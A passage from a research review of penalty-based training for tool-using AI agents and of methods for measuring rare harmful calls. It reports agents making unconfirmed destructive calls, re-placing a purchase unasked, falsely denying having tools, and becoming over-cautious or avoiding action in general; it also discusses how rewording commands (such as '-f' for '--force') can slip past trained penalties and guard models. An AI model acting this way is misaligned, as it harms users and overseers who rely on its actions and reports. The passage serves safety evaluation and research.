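The refusal pairs account for most of the model's tendency to call tools. The model trained with only these pairs declined 36 per cent of the irrelevant requests. This tendency helped in the shop, where 12 of the 13 kinds of task need a call, and this was the only penalised model to beat the control there. The other 17 classes caused the large drop in the shop score. On the hard split, either group alone lowered the score by 2.6 points.

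The refusals-only run exaggerates the effect that refusal pairs have in the full mixture. Roughly 630 of the 4,800 pairs in a full-mixture run would have been refusals, but all 4,800 were in the refusals-only run, so the model saw each refusal pair about five times. The good turn in each pair is also a tool call, so the likelihood term, like the penalty, pushed the model towards calling tools. The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the penalty.

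The column for unconfirmed calls is the clearest reason to doubt that the penalties taught caution. The model trained on the 17 classes, which include the pairs that penalise destructive calls without confirmation, still made 23 such calls in the shop, against 24 for the control. The model trained only on refusals had no pairs about confirmation and made 16, the same number as the model trained on everything. So the fall from 24 to 16 probably didn't come from the confirmation pairs.

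### A second seed

Small counts like these can change with the random seed, which affects details of training such as the order of the examples. Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the control, unlikelihood and NPO runs with a second seed. The two control runs differed by 1.2 points on the hard split and 0.9 in the shop.

Unlikelihood training still scored lower than the new control, by 3.5 points on the hard split, 16.8 in the shop and 8.3 in declining irrelevant requests. It again scored higher on multi-turn conversations, by 2.6 points.

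NPO was unstable between runs. On the hard split, the second run scored 2.8 points higher than the first and matched its control. In the shop, it scored 8.2 points lower than the first, and its unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 16 to 53. A developer would have concluded from the first run alone that NPO made the agent safer, and from the second alone that it made the agent less safe.

DPO's figure of 5 unconfirmed calls is the most promising safety result in the study, but it comes from a single run and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

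### What positive examples changed

Positive examples had much larger effects. Before any training, Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in the 498 tasks of the test split. After training without any penalty on good conversations, in which the agent asks first, it made practically none.

The habit didn't carry over to unfamiliar tools. In the shop, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls and the trained one made 24. The training seems to have tied the habit of asking to the office tools' names and weakened the model's original habit of asking before it spends money. In one conversation, the agent made a purchase the user had confirmed, then placed the order twice more when the user complained about the wording of its answer.

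Kovalenko and Redchych then changed the positive examples in three ways, one at a time:

- *Missing tools.* In a tenth of the office tasks they removed the tool that the request needed, so that the right response was a short refusal.
- *Visible effects.* They wrote each tool's effect into the description that the model reads, and renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld conversations.
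- *Near misses.* They added 1,500 public requests with tools on the right topic that couldn't do the job. The target was the untrained model's own refusal.

The table compares the results. The second column covers requests to reply to someone who never wrote.

| Positive examples | Missing sender (%) | Irrelevant requests declined (%) | Unconfirmed calls in shop | Shop, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
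| None (untrained) | 74.5 | 88.8 | 7 | 74.4 |
| Standard | 19.1 | 75.0 | 24 | 82.6 |
| With missing tools | 57.5 | 75.0 | 42 | 77.9 |
| With visible effects | 25.5 | 75.0 | 19 | 83.9 |
| With near misses | 51.1 | 89.6 | 64 | 73.9 |

The near misses brought the model back to its original level on irrelevant requests, as intended. The missing-tool examples also taught the model to decline, but they had no effect on irrelevant requests. Those examples contained requests for which no tool looked suitable, while the benchmark includes tools that look suitable but aren't. Both sets of examples improved success on missing senders, which neither had targeted. Under unlikelihood training, success on missing senders fell to 2 per cent.

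With near misses, the model did worse in the shop. Unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 24 to 64, and success on refunds for delivered orders fell from 86 to 5 per cent because the model stopped asking first. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the examples sharpened the choice between calling and declining, and led the model to skip the confirmation that should come between them. Visible effects were the only change that improved confirmation, but the fall in unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19 is within chance.

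The examples and penalties were tested under different conditions. The new examples were part of a full training run of more than 1,200 updates, while the penalties were applied for 300 updates to a model that had already finished that training. Penalties might help more if used from the start, but they might also do more damage.

Positive examples can also teach unwanted behaviour on a large scale. In the first version of the public data, several hundred conversations contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that..." A model trained on this data answered 374 of 400 simple BFCL requests without making a call, although each request came with a suitable tool. In 255 of those answers, it denied having the tool. It still scored 99.4 per cent on the office test split, so that test did not reveal the problem. Removing the refusals mostly fixed the problem, but it also removed the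 examples that had taught the model when to decline, which is why the standard version in the table declines fewer irrelevant requests than the untrained model.

Three other small models had the same trouble with confirmation. Without training, they each made one or two unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop. After the standard training, Qwen3-1.7B made 45, Falcon3-3B made 39 and Phi-4-mini made 6. With the missing-tool examples, Falcon3-3B broke none of the verifier's rules in the shop, but it had almost stopped making calls. Its calls fell from 6.2 per task to 0.01, and it solved 17 per cent of the tasks.

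### Where preference training on tool calls did help

Other experiments have found gains from training against bad tool calls, and their pairs differ from Kovalenko and Redchych's in ways that may matter.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) takes the bad action from the model itself. At each step of an expert's recording, the model proposes four actions. The program discards any that can't be read as a call or that match the expert's, and uses the most probable of the rest as the bad example. The program collects new mistakes as the model improves. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.4 per cent of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 23.8 per cent for likelihood training on the same recordings. Both versions were trained on the recordings in several call formats. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because the preference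 stage followed the likelihood stage and included more likelihood training on the expert's actions.

Mistakes sampled from the model are probable enough for a penalty to matter. In Kovalenko and Redchych's first round, ordinary training had already cut the probability of the rule-made and wasteful turns by a factor of about a thousand per token, so penalizing them may have offered little benefit while risking damage to many similar good calls.

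Chen and Yuille also found that the models needed likelihood training. Without a likelihood stage before DPO, accuracy on another tool-use benchmark fell to zero because the models no longer wrote calls that a program could read. When they kept that stage but dropped the likelihood term during DPO, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 72.5 per cent instead of 90.9.

The balance of the pairs matters too. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) trained models to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information and saying that they can't help. In half of their pairs the bad turn was the wrong choice, so calling was sometimes good and sometimes bad. In the other half both turns were calls, and the bad one lacked an argument, had a wrong value or left out a call. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a preference method related to DPO declined 77.4 per cent of BFCL's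 irrelevant requests, compared with 67.5 per cent after likelihood training on the same kind of data. It also made slightly better calls when a call was needed (54.0 against 51.7 per cent). Some of Kovalenko and Redchych's pairs penalised refusing when a call was right, but none penalised calling a tool that looked suitable but wasn't.

A large collection of pairs doesn't solve this by itself. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built 4.5 million pairs by having small models attempt calls and keeping the attempts that differed from a reference. In one pair, the only difference is that the bad call writes the currency as `USD` where the tool expects `usd`. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on samples of up to 50,000 pairs, using DPO and likelihood training in equal parts. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 77.6 per cent on BFCL's user-written requests and fell from 87.0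 to 86.8 per cent on the benchmark's own requests. The collection has no examples of declining to make a call, and the trained model was biased towards calling, as Kovalenko and Redchych's was. There was no control with likelihood training alone, so the small gain can't be attributed to the bad calls.

### How little of it concerned arguments

Only a small part of Kovalenko and Redchych's study bears on dangerous arguments. One of the 18 classes changes an argument's value, and it has at most 400 of the 7,580 pairs, so the model would have seen about 250 of them in training. Two other classes drop an argument or change its type, which usually produces an error, not a harmful action. Another changes or deletes a record by a guessed identifier. This is closer to the folder example, but the good turn reads the record first, so the lesson is about the order of calls. No run used the argument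 pairs alone, so the damage done by the other classes could have hidden any benefit from them.

The unlikelihood and NPO runs also used only one penalty weight, 0.3. A smaller weight might have avoided the losses in the shop, and a larger one might have fixed some of the mistakes, but nobody has run either.

The experiment also tested the penalties on only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and larger models may separate similar actions better. The tasks are synthetic and short, and the best solution takes about two calls. Templates produce the users' requests, and the scripted user confirms any proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong record. An agent that asks "Shall I send this to all staff?" would therefore get a yes and pass the confirmation rule.

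The closest match to a misdirected payroll file is the pair of hard-split tasks in which two contacts share a first name. The agent has to ask which one the user means before it sends or changes anything, and a correct guess counts as a failure. In the task that involved scheduling a meeting, an early version of the trained model invited the wrong person 22 times out of 45. The training pairs included a class that penalised guessing instead of asking, but it covered missing information, not ambiguous names. Every model scored zero on both tasks, whether it had been trained on penalties, on any of the positive examples, or not at all.

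## Testing what the model has learned to avoid

Suppose a developer penalises `all-staff` in the payroll call, and the agent then stops sending the file to the whole company. The agent could have learned at least four different things: to avoid the string `all-staff`, to avoid the tool `send_file`, to avoid showing pay data to people who have no right to see it, or to call tools less often in general. The developer wanted it to learn only to protect the pay data, but can't tell whether it did by testing the payroll request alone.

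### Four pairs of prompts

The two prompts in each row of the table differ in one detail. The developer runs each prompt on the penalised agent and on a control trained for just as long on good calls alone. The last column describes how the penalised agent differs from the control if it has learned the lesson in the first column.

| Learned to avoid | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference from the control |
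|---|---|---|---|
| The string | "Send the holiday calendar to the whole company", where the contact list gives the address as `all-staff` | The same, but the contact list gives `everyone` | Fails more often on A only |
| The tool | "Send the holiday calendar to Ana", with the tool `send_file` | The same, but the tool's name is `share_document` | Fails more often on A only |
| The consequence | "Upload my changes" | "Upload my changes and overwrite the shared copy" | Fewer forced uploads on A only |
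| Calling in general | "Which files are in `build`?", with a tool that lists folders | The same, but the only tool renames files | Fewer calls on both |

In the string pair, the penalised value is the correct answer to prompt A. An agent that avoids leaking pay data succeeds on both prompts, because a holiday calendar isn't confidential, while an agent that avoids the tool, or tools in general, fails on both.

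The tool pair keeps the tool's description and changes only its name. The developer should also repeat the original payroll request under the new name. If the agent misdirects the file through `share_document`, it learned caution only for `send_file`. Kovalenko and Redchych saw the habit of asking for confirmation become tied to tool names, and they propose renaming every tool in every training conversation to break the link.

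The developer uses the consequence pair to test an agent trained against `git push --force`. They rename `run_command` and count forced pushes written in ways that training didn't penalise, such as `-f` and `git push origin +main`, where the plus sign forces the push of that branch. An agent that avoids only the string `--force` will use these as often as before, or more often. If forced pushes become rarer on both prompts, the agent has either become reluctant to call tools or learned never to overwrite anything, and the developer can use the last pair to find out which.

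A penalty can also make an agent more willing to call tools, so that it uses the renaming tool when asked to list files. A test may miss this unless the unsuitable tool looks suitable. Kovalenko and Redchych's unlikelihood model correctly made no call on any of the requests that mentioned office matters but asked for no action. But on 884 user-written requests that none of the offered tools could serve, it declined 544, compared with 644 for the control. In failures they examined from before the penalties were applied, the model had picked the tool closest in topic, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. On 1,053 requests that did need a call, the unlikelihood model failed to make one 3 times, compared with 20 for the control.

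Their study also includes requests for which a penalised action is right. Training penalised cancelling an event without confirmation, but in some test requests the user said there was no need to ask. The control and the unlikelihood model succeeded on all of these requests, and the NPO and DPO models on 98 per cent. The penalties hadn't taught the models to avoid cancelling.

### Counting harmful calls

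The most direct measurement is to run the agent many times and count the harmful calls, but a count of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If the agent makes the mistake with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* clean runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove a treatment harmless.

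Showing that an agent misdirects the payroll file less than once in 100,000 requests therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs. A test of 1,000 runs is far too small, since an agent that makes the mistake once in 10,000 attempts would pass nine times in ten even without a training penalty. The DPO model in Kovalenko and Redchych's study broke no rules in 775 office tasks, but its violation rate could still be as high as about one in 260 tasks. An agent must also be much safer than the one-in-100,000 limit to pass the longer test reliably. Even with a true rate of one in a million, it would complete 300,000 clean runs only about 74 per cent of the time.

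The rule assumes that runs are independent and that the test requests resemble those the model receives in service. Under greedy decoding, a thousand repeats of one prompt normally produce the same output and count as one run. Greedy tests can also miss most of the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully under greedy decoding, but with 10,000 random samples per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test needs many wordings as well as many samples.

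They also used *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They sampled from a copy of the model that they had altered to give harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful sample by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The experiments covered harmful answers, flattery and invented facts. For tool calls, a copy of the agent trained to imitate the bad calls might serve the same purpose, though that is untested.

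### Scoring a chosen call

Scoring measures the probability of a dangerous argument without sampling. The developer fixes the prefix up to `"to": "`, appends `all-staff` and the closing quotation mark, and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives the appended tokens. One pass through the model is enough to measure the probability, however small it is. If the probability were 10⁻¹⁰, a sample count would almost always be zero, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a count couldn't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

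The result applies only to the chosen text. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, scored a fixed sentence about making chlorine gas, and note that its probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in other words. If the developer knows the alternatives, their probabilities can be added. For a set *B* of bad values after a prefix *h*,

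$$P(B \mid h) = \sum_{v \in B} \prod_t p(v_t \mid h, v_{<t})$$

Each value *v* has to include its closing quotation mark. Without it, the score for `git push --force` would include the safer `git push --force-with-lease`, and overlapping entries would count twice.

The next table applies the sum to "Upload my changes", with invented probabilities before and after a penalty on the first spelling.

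| Command | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `git push --force origin main` | 0.0200 | 0.0002 |
| `git push -f origin main` | 0.0060 | 0.0110 |
| `git push origin main --force` | 0.0030 | 0.0041 |
| `git push origin +main` | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| Total | 0.0300 | 0.0170 |

The penalised spelling became a hundred times less likely, but the chance of a forced upload fell by only 43 per cent. A developer who scored only the first row would greatly overestimate the benefit.

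No list of bad values is complete, so the total probability of the listed values is a lower bound on the probability of a bad value. When only a few values are right, the developer can also calculate an upper bound by subtracting their total probability from 1. If `ana` is the only correct recipient and has a probability of 0.97, all the wrong recipients together have a probability of at most 0.03.

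Scoring at a fixed prefix also misses prefixes that the agent would reach by itself. After training, the agent might first write "I'll use the staff list", which makes `all` nearly certain, while the developer's chosen prefix still looks safe. The developer can combine the two measurements by letting the agent run until it starts to write the recipient, scoring the known bad values there without executing the call, and averaging their total probability over many runs. A thousand runs give a good estimate for those values if every run carries a risk of about one in 100,000, but they will probably miss a risk that comes from one request in 10,000 where the agent is almost certain to write `all`.

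To estimate that kind of risk, Jones and colleagues convert each request's probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. A straight line through these points predicts the highest probability in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that requests in real use resemble those in the test.

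### The same action in a different form

Experiments on unlearning show that suppressing one form of an answer can leave other forms available. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained models to forget facts about 200 famous people. With gradient ascent, the probability that a Llama model gave the right answer fell by 42 per cent on ordinary questions. When the model had to spell the same answer one character at a time, which uses different tokens, the probability fell by only 15 per cent. With NPO, the falls were 47 and 17 per cent. These gaps would be expected if the model had learned to avoid a particular string.

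A Mistral model appeared to forget more, but much of this was general damage. Gradient ascent cut its probability for the spelled-out answers by 55 per cent, but also cut its probability for spelled-out answers about other people by 42 per cent. The equivalent check for a tool-using agent is to measure correct calls in the new form as well as harmful ones.

Results across languages are mixed. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script, and found that training blocked fewer than 20 per cent of the alternative routes to a fact as fully as it blocked the trained one. Training on Hindi questions in Latin letters had little effect on the same questions in Hindi's own script. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting could transfer substantially between languages, though a simple change to the model's internal activity could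 restore the facts. Transfer is possible, but a developer can't assume it will extend to an untested spelling, or to the types of weakness that SafeCoder's training data left out.

The closest evidence on surface form in tool calls concerns *guards*, separate models that approve or block an agent's calls before they run. In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote the JSON call in each of 1,938 recorded actions as a Python call and as a shell command. A program converted each version back and confirmed that the tool and arguments were unchanged. They also wrote a prose version and one without the agent's stated reasoning. To measure how much a guard's verdicts change for trivial reasons, they added a space to the original action or an unused tool to the tool list.

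The large general-purpose models among the eleven guards hardly changed their verdicts when the format changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each of the 1,220 actions from one of the two sources the same verdict in JSON, Python and shell form. Four of the five specialised guards blocked more of the harmless actions from that source in shell form, by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard, which had trained on JSON calls, went from blocking 8 per cent of these harmless actions to 29 per cent.

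The fifth specialised guard, StepGuard, had also been trained on JSON calls, but its error rates barely changed. Its training data contrasted different actions in the same context, much as a pair does. This result is encouraging for training on pairs, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the cause. Guards judge calls they didn't write, so the study can't show whether an agent penalised for writing `--force` would switch to `-f`. Converting calls to one standard form completely removed the effect of the Python and shell versions, so a developer who uses a guard to count harmful calls should convert them first.

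### Whether the lesson survives later training

Developers often keep training an agent after its safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests the effect of this further training using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space by deleting files. A language model grades each run's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

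Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO first on safety and then on helpfulness. The measure of persistence compares three versions of each model:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}$$

With one of the two settings, Phi-4 scored 1.55 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.66 after safety training alone and 2.39 after both, so about 76 per cent of the gain remained. The average over the four models was 84 per cent with either setting. Individual results ranged from 64 per cent (95 per cent interval 50 to 78) to slightly over 100 per cent.

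The later helpfulness training may not have been a hard test of whether the effects of safety training persist. Averaged over the four models with the same setting as the Phi-4 example, helpfulness was 2.22 before any of this training and 2.21 after helpfulness training alone. On the safety-trained models, helpfulness training raised it only from 1.48 to 1.62. Plaut acknowledges that the effects could have persisted because the helpfulness training was generally ineffective. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

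It is also unclear which learned behavior persisted. Safety training cut helpfulness from 2.22 to 1.48, and an agent that refuses everything normally gets the top safety score, so some of the safety gain could come from avoiding action in general. One safety-trained model asked for a missing drug dose that the original model had guessed, which is what a developer would want, but the average scores don't distinguish this behavior from general avoidance.

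Plaut's loss covered every token the agent wrote in a run, and the good and bad runs could differ throughout, so the result doesn't show whether a penalty on only the three tokens of `all-staff` would last. It might not, since further training easily revived forgotten text in Yin and colleagues' unlearning experiments. A developer can check by scoring the same bad recipients at the same prefixes after each later round of training, especially a round that contains legitimate messages to `all-staff`.
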